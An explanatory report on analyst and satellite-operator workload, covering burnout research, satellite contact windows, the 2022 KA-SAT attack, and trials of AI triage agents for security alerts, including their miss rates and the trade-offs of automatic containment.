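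Even a solid correlation would not show that low heart rate variability causes poor judgement, because something else, such as physical fitness, might affect both. The researchers took their heart measurements at rest before the exercise, so the results show differences between cadets, not the effects of stress. On this evidence, a SOC has no good reason to select analysts by heart rate variability. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked daily changes in cadets' mood to how heavy they found the team's workload, but it was unclear whether this affected the outcome of the exercise.

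The cadets' ratings suggest caution about the NSA operators' confidence. Cadets who thought their team had done well tended to be in teams that gave fewer correct answers to the three harder questions. The relationship was weak and was not significant in the researchers' follow-up analysis.

### Night shifts and long incidents

Attackers can choose to work at night or over a holiday, so many SOCs need staff around the clock. Keeping two analysts on duty at all times takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight people working 40 hours each, without allowing for illness or holidays. A team of nine, like the one at the NCSA, could barely manage this, and a long incident would use up the few hours it had to spare.

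Dykstra and Paul cite a 2013 US Air Force study in which shift work, shift changes and long hours contributed to stress and burnout among cyber warfare operators. In *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession*, Rangarajan, Nobles and colleagues (2025) report 2023 interviews with ten former NSA operators. Six mentioned effects on their sleep. Several slept much better after leaving, but others still had trouble years later. Most had left because of normal career progression. The next most common reason was a better balance between work and home, and none gave pay as a reason.

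Eight of the ten operators spoke enthusiastically about the mission, and several said they would go back immediately but their spouses would never allow it. The researchers think this enthusiasm may have hidden the harm and kept some operators in the job too long. If so, managers cannot rely on committed staff to say when they need to stop.

The NSA team recommended compulsory rest between operations, similar to the rules for aircrew, and compulsory breaks during them. Working in teams would let one operator rest while another carried on. These precautions are sensible, but the interviews covered people's memories of stress and sleep, and did not test their decisions. Neither the interviews nor the NSA survey compared the same people's accuracy by day and by night, so a SOC cannot use them to estimate how many more attacks it would miss at night.

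### Burnout and turnover

Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Burnout in Cybersecurity Incident Responders*, found burnout in 19 of 35 incident responders. Those with burnout often worked more than 40 hours a week and slept badly. Records of their computer use also showed more email, more meetings and more work with colleagues after hours. These records are more objective than a questionnaire, but they measure how much people worked, not how well. It is also unclear whether the extra work caused the burnout, because burnt-out people may need longer to do the same work.

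Surveys of employees may miss some of the worst cases of stress and burnout. Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Exodus*, cite a survey by Arora and Hastings in which 60% of practitioners said they were unlikely to tell management about stress or burnout. They studied 354,861 posts from five Reddit communities, using a language model to label symptoms of burnout and any stated intention to leave a job or the profession. The model labelled at least one symptom in 12,237 posts, and the table covers those with exactly one.

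| Only symptom in the post | Posts that also mention leaving |
|---|---|
| Mental distance (indifference or cynicism about the work) | 40.7% |
| Exhaustion | 20.8% |
| Emotional impairment | 11.7% |
| Cognitive impairment | 7.9% |

Exhausted people tended to write about shortages of staff and other resources. Mental distance appeared more often with disillusionment about technology or a clash of values, and had no significant link with complaints about resources. Cutting the number of alerts might therefore help exhausted analysts, but it might not persuade those who feel mentally distant from their work to stay.

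About three-quarters of the posts came from a community for system administrators, many of whom do security work only as part of a wider job. Human coders also agreed less often about mental distance than about exhaustion. The percentages show which complaints accompany thoughts of leaving, but they cannot predict a SOC's turnover because people who post about leaving may not resign.

Mehjabin and colleagues also checked whether posts about burnout increased in the weeks after severe software vulnerabilities were disclosed, when staff have to repair systems quickly. They found no convincing link. Only one of the many combinations they tested was significant, which they attributed to chance. Burnout may instead build up over months, which a week-by-week comparison would not detect. A SOC that reviews its staff's wellbeing only after major incidents could miss burnout for the same reason.

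## Conditions in satellite ground control

Stress, fatigue and interruptions affect both satellite operators and SOC analysts, but operators' deadlines also depend on the satellite's orbit. An operator who turns away for a few minutes may find that the satellite has gone below the horizon, while an analyst can usually resume an interrupted investigation after the same delay.

Several teams may monitor a ground segment. *Ground Segment Cyber Defenses and Risk-Based Tiering* (Bailey and de Naray, 2026), guidance from the non-profit Aerospace Corporation, sorts the segment's defences into eight layers and 78 sub-layers. It puts the network operations centre in the network layer, and the SOC, its sensors and its SIEM in the incident-response layer. The ground segment also includes the mission operations centre, where people fly the spacecraft. The guidance does not use these categories to assign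 staff, so a small company might give all three jobs to the same two people. In a larger company, the person who sees a suspicious login may never see the spacecraft's telemetry, the readings it sends about its own condition.

### A contact window from start to finish

A satellite in a low orbit crosses the sky quickly. If *P* is the time it takes to circle the Earth, *R* the Earth's radius and *h* the satellite's height, a pass directly over the ground station lasts about

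$$T = \frac{P}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

with the arccosine in radians. A satellite 500 km up circles the Earth in about 94 minutes, so it stays above the horizon for eleven and a half minutes at most. Hills, buildings and the atmosphere weaken the signal near the horizon. If the antenna can use only the part of the pass more than five degrees above it, about nine minutes remain. Passes off to one side are shorter still.

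The table divides up an imaginary ten-minute pass. In practice the tasks overlap, and software does much of the routine work.

| Part of the pass | Operator's task | What an interruption could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Check the antenna booking and the list of commands | A wrong command stays on the list |
| First minute (acquisition of signal) | Confirm that the antenna has found the satellite | Less time for everything else |
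| Next two minutes | Read the telemetry, including battery charge, temperatures and orientation | The operator misses an early sign of trouble |
| Next three minutes | Send commands and check that the satellite accepts each one | A half-finished upload, or a command sent twice |
| Next three minutes | Download data and check that it arrives intact | Gaps in the data, which the satellite may later overwrite |
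| Last minute (loss of signal) | Confirm that the satellite has the right instructions until the next pass | The satellite leaves with the wrong ones |

Suppose the alert about the São Paulo login arrives four minutes into the pass, and the account belongs to someone who can send commands. A ten-minute investigation would end four minutes after the pass was over. Passing the alert to a SOC saves the operator most of that work, but the operator is still interrupted, because the analyst's quickest check is to phone the control room and ask who is logged in.

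A satellite in a near-polar orbit typically passes within range of a mid-latitude station on two or three consecutive orbits, then not again for about ten hours. If the operator misses the last of these passes, the commands may have to wait that long unless another station can send them.

Six ten-minute passes take up an hour a day, so an alert arriving at a random time would have about a 4% chance of coming during one. The real figure is probably higher, because benign triggers are likely to cluster around passes as staff log in, move files and open connections to prepare. An intruder can also use published orbits to time an attack for a pass.

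### One satellite or several hundred

The operator of a single satellite works intensely for short periods, with long gaps between them to deal with alerts. A large constellation has no such gaps, because some satellites are always in contact with the ground. Software has to run most of these contacts, and people handle the exceptions.

A company with 300 satellites, each making six passes a day, would handle 1,800 passes a day, or 75 an hour. If software completed 99% of them without help, only 18 a day would need a person, which is less than one an hour. If a faulty update or an intruder in the shared control software disrupted every pass, all 75 an hour would need a person. At ten minutes each, they would take the full attention of more than twelve people, on a shift the company might have staffed for one.

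The average workload does not show this risk, or the bursts of alerts in the queueing model. The disrupted passes may all have the same cause, and one good diagnosis would then deal with most of them. But the operator has to recognise that cause after hours in which almost nothing happened.

*Smart Interfaces for Decisive Counterspace Operations* (Ianni, Friskie and colleagues, 2004) described a very different way of working at the US Air Force, whose control centres needed several people for each satellite. Losing one satellite also matters less to a constellation. However, *The Earth–Space Interface* (Ourahli, 2026) points out that constellations in low orbit need more antennas and receivers, which makes the ground equipment more exposed even as the satellites become less vulnerable.

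### Fault, accident or attack

Suppose a pass begins and the satellite doesn't answer. At least five kinds of cause could explain the silence.

| Cause | What might have happened | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The satellite's transmitter failed | Earlier telemetry that shows it weakening |
| Space weather | Charged particles upset the satellite's computer | Space weather reports and trouble on other satellites |
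| Jamming | Another transmitter is drowning out the signal | A distant ground station that can still hear the satellite |
| Operator's mistake | Someone loaded yesterday's orbit file, so the antenna is pointing at empty sky | The record of file changes |
| Intrusion | An intruder loaded that file on purpose | Login records, and a call to the person whose account it was |

The last two causes look identical on the operator's screen. Only the login records can distinguish them, and those may be on a different team's screen. Other causes are also hard to distinguish. Ianni and colleagues cite a US Air Force official who thought the equipment of the time made it "very hard to tell" when a satellite was under attack. They also warn that the effects of space weather can at first look like a physical or electromagnetic attack.

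Most operators would first look for a fault to explain an anomaly, and they would usually be right. Suppose intrusions cause one in 500 anomalies, and a suspicious login to the command computer is 50 times as likely to turn up around the time of an anomaly if an intruder caused it. By Bayes' rule, someone who knows about both the anomaly and the login should put the chance of an intrusion at about 9%. The mission team sees only the anomaly and would put it at 0.2%. The SOC sees only the login and may have a hundred like it. Each team could reasonably do nothing, even though their combined information gives them good reason to investigate.

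All of these checks depend on accurate screens. An intruder who controls the ground software may be able to replay old telemetry, hide a command from the log or change a battery reading. The operator might then believe a satellite is healthy when it is in trouble, or try to rescue one that is fine.

Comparing independent records can expose some of this. For example, Ianni and colleagues proposed voice commands for their software that could call up the number of commands the ground sent and the number the satellite counted. If the satellite counted more, someone else may have sent the extra commands. But both numbers reach the operator through the ground system, so an intruder with enough access could make them match. A reading from a separate station with its own software is harder to fake, though arranging one may take longer than the satellite's pass.

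### When isolation does more harm than the intruder

If an analyst isolates an office computer by mistake, its user loses some working time. If the analyst isolates a command computer, satellite operators can miss a pass. They may have needed that pass to download a day's images, command a manoeuvre to avoid a collision, or make a last attempt to turn a failing satellite's solar panels towards the Sun.

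Bailey and de Naray report that US federal guidance on information about space operations treats confidentiality as a low concern, but integrity (that nobody has tampered with the information) and availability (that staff can get at it when they need it) as high ones. Isolating a system protects integrity but gives up availability. Ground systems can rarely be separated permanently because, as Bailey and de Naray note, modern ones have to exchange information with one another.

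A simple rule shows when isolation makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that an alert reflects a real intruder, *a* the chance that such an intruder would wreck the satellite during this pass, and *b* the chance that missing the pass would wreck it. If the satellite's survival is all that matters, the operator should isolate the computer when

$$p \times a > b$$

If *p* is 1% and *a* is 10%, the left side is 0.1%. A healthy satellite can almost certainly survive a missed pass, so isolation looks sensible. But if the satellite is tumbling and its battery is running down, *b* might be 5%. The operator should then keep the link unless an intrusion is more likely than not.

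The rule does not account for the value of the lost data. An operator who isolated the computer for every alert with a 1% chance of being real would disrupt 99 passes over false alarms for each intruder stopped, and the satellite's owner would soon object.

The team and an intruder who depends on the same ground station can command the satellite only while it is overhead, so isolating the ground computer disrupts operations most when the intruder can do the most damage. Once the signal is lost, the team can disconnect the computer with little disruption until the next pass. But satellites also store commands to carry out later, and disconnecting the computer does not cancel the ones already on board. Automatic containment could act before anyone considers the timing or the stored commands. The software at QNET isolated a computer in 128 seconds, which is quick enough to cut off a pass that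 has just started.

Isolating a whole network is more disruptive than isolating one computer. The World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025) describes how Poland's space agency disconnected its network from the internet in March 2025 to contain a breach and secure its data. It also reports disruption to the agency's operations.

### How often attackers target the space sector

*Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) reports 407 cyber operations against the space sector that year. The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich counted them by searching hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources. According to *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026), none affected a satellite in orbit, because the weak point is on the ground.

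This method over-represents activist groups, which usually announce when they have knocked a space company's website offline, relative to spies who stay quiet inside a control network. It can also both miss real operations and include false claims. The Jerusalem Post, covering an earlier ETH Zurich study of 237 operations, notes that the true number was probably larger, but also that attackers had invented or recycled some of the leaks they claimed.

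The attacks also come in bursts. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports more than 67 attacks during the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel in June 2025, which is over five a day and about five times the average for the year. A satellite company might therefore face most of its attacks in the weeks when its customers most need the service.

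None of these figures measures an operator's workload or the share of alerts that are attacks. One operation might set off no alerts or thousands, and the 407 operations were spread across an industry.

### The attack on KA-SAT

The best-documented attack on a satellite ground network hit the KA-SAT network on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. KA-SAT is a broadband satellite in geostationary orbit, so it stays above the same point on the Equator. Its operators don't have to wait for it to pass overhead, but they also have no gap between passes when they could disconnect a computer with little disruption.

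The American company Viasat owned the satellite, but Skylogic, an Italian subsidiary of the previous owner, managed two of the network's three sections (Mura, 2024, *An analysis of the cyberattack against ViaSat of February 2022*). The network served between 110,000 and 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

The table combines Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) with Mura's reconstruction from two talks that Viasat staff gave in 2023. Times are in UTC, one hour behind Italian time.

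| Time | Attackers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, 23 February | Failed several times to log in to a VPN in Turin, then succeeded | No known response |
| About 20:00 to 21:00 | Reached a management server with a second set of credentials | No known response |
| About midnight | Put a data-wiping program on the server that sends files to modems | No known response |
| 03:02, 24 February | Flooded the network with traffic from modems in Ukraine | Worked to force those modems offline while others took their place |
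| About the same time | | Saw the number of connected modems begin to fall |
| 04:15 to about 05:00 | | Saw large numbers of modems across Europe drop out |
| Next several hours | Continued the flood | Tried to stabilise the network |

In Viasat's written account, staff had been fighting the flood for 73 minutes when the mass loss of modems began. The 2023 talks seem to reverse the order. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covers one of the talks, puts the wiping program first and has the flood begin as Viasat was bringing in the US National Security Agency (NSA). CyberScoop's report on the same talk adds that Viasat discovered the second part of the attack only later.

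The two versions may describe different floods. *Defending KA-SAT* (Colaluca, 2023), a talk by Viasat's chief information security officer and a colleague, refers to several distinct network attacks that continued for many weeks. The traffic at 03:02 could have been the first of these, and the flood in the press reports a later one. The attackers may also have started wiping modems before staff noticed the traffic, which would explain the early decline. The evidence suggests that staff detected the flood before the mass loss of modems, but it does not show which attack began first.

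The flood also gave staff a plausible but incomplete explanation for the fall in the number of connected modems after 03:02. A modem has to ask a server for a network address before it can connect. Mura describes how the attackers used real subscribers' identities to send false messages about these addresses, which caused the network to disconnect modems. At one point the servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so disconnected modems could not reconnect.

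A modem that the flood had disconnected would keep trying to reconnect, but Viasat observed that tens of thousands of modems never tried, which pointed to a second cause. The program had overwritten their memory. To notice this, someone had to spot missing reconnection requests during a flood of other requests. Colaluca reports that examining the modems confirmed the damage within 36 hours. The attack eventually disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, more than a third of the network.

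Some researchers doubted that the flood had happened. In a 2022 *Aerospace America* article on the dispute, the journalist Valentino quotes Gregory Falco, who studied the attack at Johns Hopkins University and saw no empirical evidence of the flood. Falco argued that a wiped modem can't send anything. That is true, but Viasat attributed the traffic to other modems that were still working, and the later talks explained how the flood worked. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta accepted that the flood happened and speculated that it was meant to distract Skylogic's engineers while the wiping program spread.

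If Santamarta is right, the attackers deliberately overloaded the people as well as the servers. But the flood was also useful for keeping the surviving modems offline, and it lasted for weeks, much longer than a distraction would need to. The attackers may have wanted both effects, but nothing published about their plans shows that they intended to overload the people.

Answering outside enquiries added to Viasat's workload. According to The Record, Viasat's security chief said that airlines, a wind farm and government network operators wanted to know whether the attack had affected them, and that foreign agencies were asking for hourly updates. Twenty callers who each needed three minutes an hour would take up all of one person's time. Viasat eventually dealt with its own customers and partners and left the governments to the NSA.

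The evidence that KA-SAT was a case of operator overload is weak. Neither Viasat's overview nor the press reports give the number of staff on duty, the number of alerts they received or their response times. It is also unclear whether the failed logins raised an alert. The intruders were inside the network for at least six hours before the flood, and they wiped the modems with legitimate management commands. Staff may have missed warnings because they had too many, or they may have received none. Viasat's security chief said that better "hygiene" could probably have stopped the less sophisticated part of the attack, which suggests that the main problem was poor preventive security rather than staff missing alerts.

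### What is known about the operators

*Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues from the US research organisation MITRE, compares people who keep satellites safe in orbit with air traffic controllers. Both depend on automation, keep watch around the clock and have workloads that rise and fall sharply. The paper argues that as software takes over, people do less and monitor more, which raises the risk of complacency. It also cites research finding that monotonous or partly automated work causes more mental fatigue than demanding work. A quiet night with a well-automated constellation could therefore leave an operator poorly prepared for a sudden surge in workload.

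Alertness also follows the body clock. People who sleep at night are least alert between about three and five in the morning, with a second low point twelve hours later. The KA-SAT flood began at 04:02 in Turin, during the first of these periods, though it was early evening at Viasat's headquarters in California. Nobody can tell whether the hour made a difference without a record of who was on duty and how long they had been awake.

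Stilwell and colleagues want satellite companies to adopt aviation's methods, such as managing fatigue as an organisational risk and encouraging staff to report mistakes without fear of punishment. They think military operators already have a culture that keeps people rested and trained, but that commercial companies may lack the resources to copy it. The advice is sensible but rests on aviation research, and they present no measurements of satellite operators.

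The comparison is also weaker for cyberattacks than for collisions, the paper's main concern. Its argument is about whether people are fit to use the means they have of detecting a failure. An intruder who falsifies telemetry removes those means, so even a rested and attentive operator could watch a false display all night without detecting the attack. Unlike a controller with a radar screen, a satellite operator may have no other view of the spacecraft.

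There is little controlled evidence on how operators diagnose attacks. Ianni and colleagues, at the Air Force Research Laboratory, tested software meant to help people recognise an attack on a satellite. Their six volunteers had no experience of satellite operations, and under the study plan they were to come from the staff of Sytronics, the contractor that helped develop the software. Three used the software's voice commands and automated assistants, and the other three did not.

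Each volunteer received a report that something was wrong with a satellite, then followed a flowchart of up to six questions, including whether the problem had occurred over unfriendly territory, near a foreign satellite or in hazardous space weather, and whether other satellites had had trouble in the same place. The four scenarios were an attack from the ground, an attack from space, bad space weather and a problem with no pattern. Without the software, the first question alone took 13 steps of opening menus and reading reports, whereas with it the volunteer spoke the question, waited for the answer and said "OK".

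The group with the software seemed much faster and more accurate. The researchers acknowledged that the study was too small for the results to be statistically significant, and much of the benefit probably came from skipping the menus. The volunteers were supposed to verify the assistants' answers, and nobody had told them that the answers would always be right. Because the assistants never gave a wrong answer, the results cannot show whether the volunteers would have caught an error or simply said "OK" to it.

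None of the scenarios involved an intrusion, and the flowchart had no branch for one. If an intruder had used the ground system to tamper with a single satellite, away from foreign satellites and bad weather, a volunteer who followed every step correctly would have reported "no trend". The flowchart also relied on position and telemetry data that such an intruder might falsify.

The experiments on interrupted network analysts offer some guidance, but their participants did not have to control a spacecraft at the same time. A more useful trial would give experienced operators a simulated satellite pass with a fault, an intrusion or both, and vary when the security alert arrived. It would need to record errors in controlling the satellite as well as in judging the alert, because an operator could judge the alert correctly and still fail to complete the work planned for the pass.

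## Checking the verdicts and actions of automated tools

A triage agent is an AI system that investigates alerts and issues a verdict on each. If one handles the São Paulo login first, it looks up the network address, searches the account's history and writes a short report, perhaps concluding that the employee was using a VPN. The analyst then has to check that conclusion and the reasons for it, instead of starting from two cities and a timestamp.

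An agent can save analysts a great deal of work by collecting in seconds the facts they otherwise gather by hand. If the SOC also closes alerts without review when the agent judges them benign, most alerts never reach a person.

### Why a wrong verdict is hard to see

A report contains only what the agent found, and the agent may not have looked for something important. The report on the São Paulo login might correctly state that the address belongs to a VPN provider, but omit that the user then set the mailbox to forward everything to an outside account. The verdict would then be wrong even though every sentence in the report was true. To discover the omission, the analyst would have to repeat part of the investigation, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries that a language model wrote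 alone often left out critical details or contained errors.

A good agent's errors are also rare and so, like rare attacks, are easier to miss. Multitasking probably increases automation bias further because checking takes time and attention away from other tasks. Suppose it takes one minute to accept a report and eight to check it properly. On a quiet afternoon the analyst can easily spare the extra seven minutes. During a satellite pass they could use up most of the contact window, although the chance of finding an error is no higher. Checking also requires the analyst to keep the verdict in doubt while comparing several records, which is difficult during another task. An analyst who loses track can fall back on the agent's verdict, which is not possible with a raw alert. This explanation is an inference from research on interruptions and competing tasks, in which participants had no agent's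 verdict to rely on.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that other differences tend to even out. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that classifies emails employees have reported as suspicious. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside the company. Bono excluded another 13 because their scores were very low.

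| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Saw the agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | No |
| Sorted queue only | 59 | "Malicious" verdicts first | No |
| Verdicts shown | 56 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Yes |

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react, reversing some verdicts and attaching reasons that suited the false ones. For example, a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365 received the reasons the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

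Each analyst judged 25 emails, of which five were malicious and 20 harmless. The agent's verdict was wrong for one email in each group. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" and 95% of "benign" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they judged. For every email, all the analysts could open screenshots, the message text, its links and safe copies of any attachments. Those who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct decision on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

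The analysts who saw the verdicts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the organisation closes every email with a "benign" verdict without human review, as the product does. In the trial, the analysts reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the gain only from their work on the emails with "malicious" verdicts.

The figure also uses the original 93 emails, on which the agent made no errors. In Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples, about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct, and the agent caught about 80% of malicious emails. At that accuracy, the gain falls to a factor of 5.0, or to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%.

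Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to analysts not opening emails that the agent had judged benign, and the other 17% to the verdicts and reasons that they did read. In the original sample, an analyst without the agent would open more than eight emails for each malicious one.

The planted errors had very different effects depending on their direction.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's response | Verdicts shown | Control | Significant difference |
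|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Agreed it was malicious | 88% | 82% | No |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| "Benign", correct | Agreed it was harmless | 86% | 65% | Yes |
| "Benign", wrong | Missed a malicious email | 46% | 17% | Yes |

Analysts checked the "malicious" verdicts rather than simply approving them, spending 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group did, about 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but they match the total for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) A wrong "benign" verdict made analysts far more likely to miss an attack. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the result amounts to about 26 misses among 56 people, against about nine among 52. It does not show how often one analyst would miss such emails over a long shift, or whether people would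 become more careful after discovering an error.

### Whether people should review "benign" verdicts

Bono concludes that people should stop reviewing "benign" verdicts, because analysts mostly agree with them and the review takes time. The opposite reading is that showing analysts the verdicts weakened their review. Analysts who did not see the verdicts caught 83% of the kind of malicious email that the agent missed, so people could have found most of the agent's misses if they had not been shown its verdicts.

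One can estimate the drawbacks of each policy from the trial's results. Suppose employees report 500 emails, 100 of them malicious, and the agent is 80% accurate in both senses. It labels 400 emails benign, but 20 of those are malicious.

| Policy for the 400 "benign" verdicts | Malicious emails recovered, of 20 | Harmless emails wrongly flagged, of 380 | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close them unseen | 0 | 0 | None |
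| Review them with the verdict shown | About 11 | About 53 | About 12 hours |
| Review them with the verdict hidden | About 17 | About 133 | About 16 hours |

Even the weakened review recovers about half of the missed attacks, at a little over an hour of work for each. That is a lot of time to spend catching a crude scam, but little for catching an email that would have given an intruder a satellite operator's password. Hiding the verdict recovers more attacks but brings back nearly all the work the agent was meant to remove, which is one argument for reviewing only a sample.

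When the agent called an email benign, seeing that verdict made analysts more reluctant to call the email malicious but hardly worse at telling malicious emails from benign ones. On the signal detection measures introduced earlier, calculated from group averages, sensitivity was about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 among analysts who saw the verdict, while the criterion rose from about −0.3 to 0.5.

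Some of that reluctance was sensible, since 19 of the 20 "benign" verdicts were correct. An analyst who copied every verdict without opening an email would have scored 35 points out of 40. Going by the averages, the analysts who saw the verdicts scored about 33 and the control group about 29. Under the trial's scoring, analysts would have scored higher by trusting the verdicts more. A SOC that considers a missed attack far worse than four needless escalations should not want its analysts to follow the same incentives.

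The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. In the sorted queue, the planted miss was always the only malicious email among the last 20, so analysts had become used to harmless emails by the time they reached it. The group with a sorted queue and no verdicts saw the emails in the same order. Its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the display, but Bono's comparison of responses includes only the other two groups.

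Real misses could be harder to catch than planted ones. The planted misses were emails that the agent had classified correctly, but an email that deceives an agent may also deceive people. If so, reviewers would catch fewer than 17 of 20 real misses, even with the agent's verdicts hidden.

Bono's claim that the agent saves time without reducing protection is also uncertain. When the agent was 80% accurate, it and its reviewers together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to about four percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to test whether the catch rate with the agent stayed within three points of manual review, but it was too small to rule out a larger loss.

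### How often triage agents are wrong

Closing alerts on an agent's verdict without human review is only as safe as the agent is accurate, and agents have missed many attacks in recent tests on a wider range of alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity on a test network, 225 of them related to an attack. Each agent started with one alert and had to search a working SIEM for evidence before dismissing or escalating it. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

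The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. The most accurate design dismissed 80% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 28% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Someone auditing a "benign" verdict should therefore check whether the agent found evidence for a harmless explanation.

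Asking an agent to review its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 correct ones, while another corrected 25 and spoiled 132. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so investigating the 13,800 alerts that reached the NCSA's analysts each day would cost about $1,500.

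The improvement is large, but the test was narrow. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. With hindsight, a person could have caught 98% of the attack alerts by escalating alerts from those two rules and ignoring everything else. The new system also missed four of the five alerts about service scanning and attempts to gain higher privileges, although five is too few to establish a miss rate. It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts.

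*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incident investigations and 135 alerts, and found that recent models significantly outperformed their predecessors, especially on complex tasks. But a current model can still dismiss real attacks if it has too much authority. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's network with 73 attacks, 39 of which the detection software found. Google's Gemini 4 then reviewed the alerts and could close any it judged benign. It removed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks.

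Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. In the revised system, the most serious alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only with high confidence. The detection software also linked related accounts and machines, so each attack tended to set off several alerts, and analysts would usually still see the attack if the model wrongly dismissed one. Across three simulated networks, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25. On three new networks, it dismissed four of 23.

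### Advice or automatic containment

An agent with permission to act can stop an attack before anyone reads its report. Canale compared automated action with human review by feeding a model's verdicts on the 73 attacks into a simulation of the response. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the software immediately isolated the affected account or machine if the model called the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closed alerts the model called benign and sent the rest to a person.

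| Result | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Wrongful actions a day | Not reported | 2 of 16 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast as the other policy but stopped about half as many attacks, mainly because it closed alerts as well as isolating machines. When the model wrongly classified an attack as benign, the software discarded the alert, so nobody could notice the mistake. Neither policy could contain the 34 attacks that the detection software had missed.

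The two times also come from different sets of attacks. The 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 that were contained automatically or after referral to a person, and these may have been the more obvious ones. So the software might not have contained the other 15 in nine minutes even if it had kept their alerts open.

Canale's simulated reviewers had a realistic delay but no stated error rate, so their results are probably better than real reviewers would achieve. If they had missed attacks as often as Bono's control group missed malicious emails, they would have contained about 25 attacks instead of 32. That is still more than 17, though judging an email differs from judging an intrusion. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews would also take nearly 13 hours of work a day, and a real team could fall behind. The simulation also did not test how reviewers respond to the model's advice, because they did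 not read its verdicts. Reviewers who saw a wrong "benign" verdict might have dismissed some of the same attacks that the software did.

A SOC could let software act on alerts but not close them. The software would isolate machines immediately on a confident "malicious" verdict, while a person still reviewed its "benign" verdicts. Canale tested a stricter threshold for action, 95% confidence, which reduced wrongful actions to 1.3 a day, but did not test this arrangement.

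The simulation produced two wrongful actions and 14 correct ones a day, but its company had only 200 employees and suffered dozens of attacks a day, far more than a real one would. With two wrongful actions a day, a company that was attacked once a week would see at least 14 wrongful actions for every correct one. Canale's example of a wrongful action is isolating an engineer who was responding to an incident. Similarly, software could be most likely to lock out satellite operators when they are rescuing a failing spacecraft, because that may involve unusual hours, emergency access and rarely used commands.

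### How analysts come to trust or distrust a tool

Analysts' trust in a tool is well calibrated when they rely on it about as much as its accuracy in that situation warrants. Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied how trust develops as people work through a series of alerts with an AI tool's recommendations in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*. The alerts in their simulated SOC included clear attacks, harmless events and misleading cases. The researchers logged each decision and how long it took, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

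Some participants accepted more recommendations as the session went on, decided faster and described their choices as obvious. Others became sceptical after the tool made an early mistake and kept overriding it even when its later advice was correct. Both habits tended to last. Participants, including some who had already expressed doubts about the tool, were also more likely to accept advice worded assertively than similar advice with qualifications.

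The study suggests that an agent's first week in a SOC could shape how analysts treat it for months, but the evidence for this is limited. The paper does not give the number of participants, and not all of them were SOC analysts. It also attributes the two habits to whether people encountered early errors or early successes, yet states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. The groups may therefore have differed in whether they noticed the early errors, in which case the sceptics might simply have been more careful.

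Analysts in a working SOC who are free to choose how they use language models seem to use them mostly for help with their own investigations. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 over ten months. Ndichu and colleagues report that 31% of the questions concerned commands, such as what a line of code on a suspicious computer would do, and 22% concerned writing or editing text. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, reports in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions.

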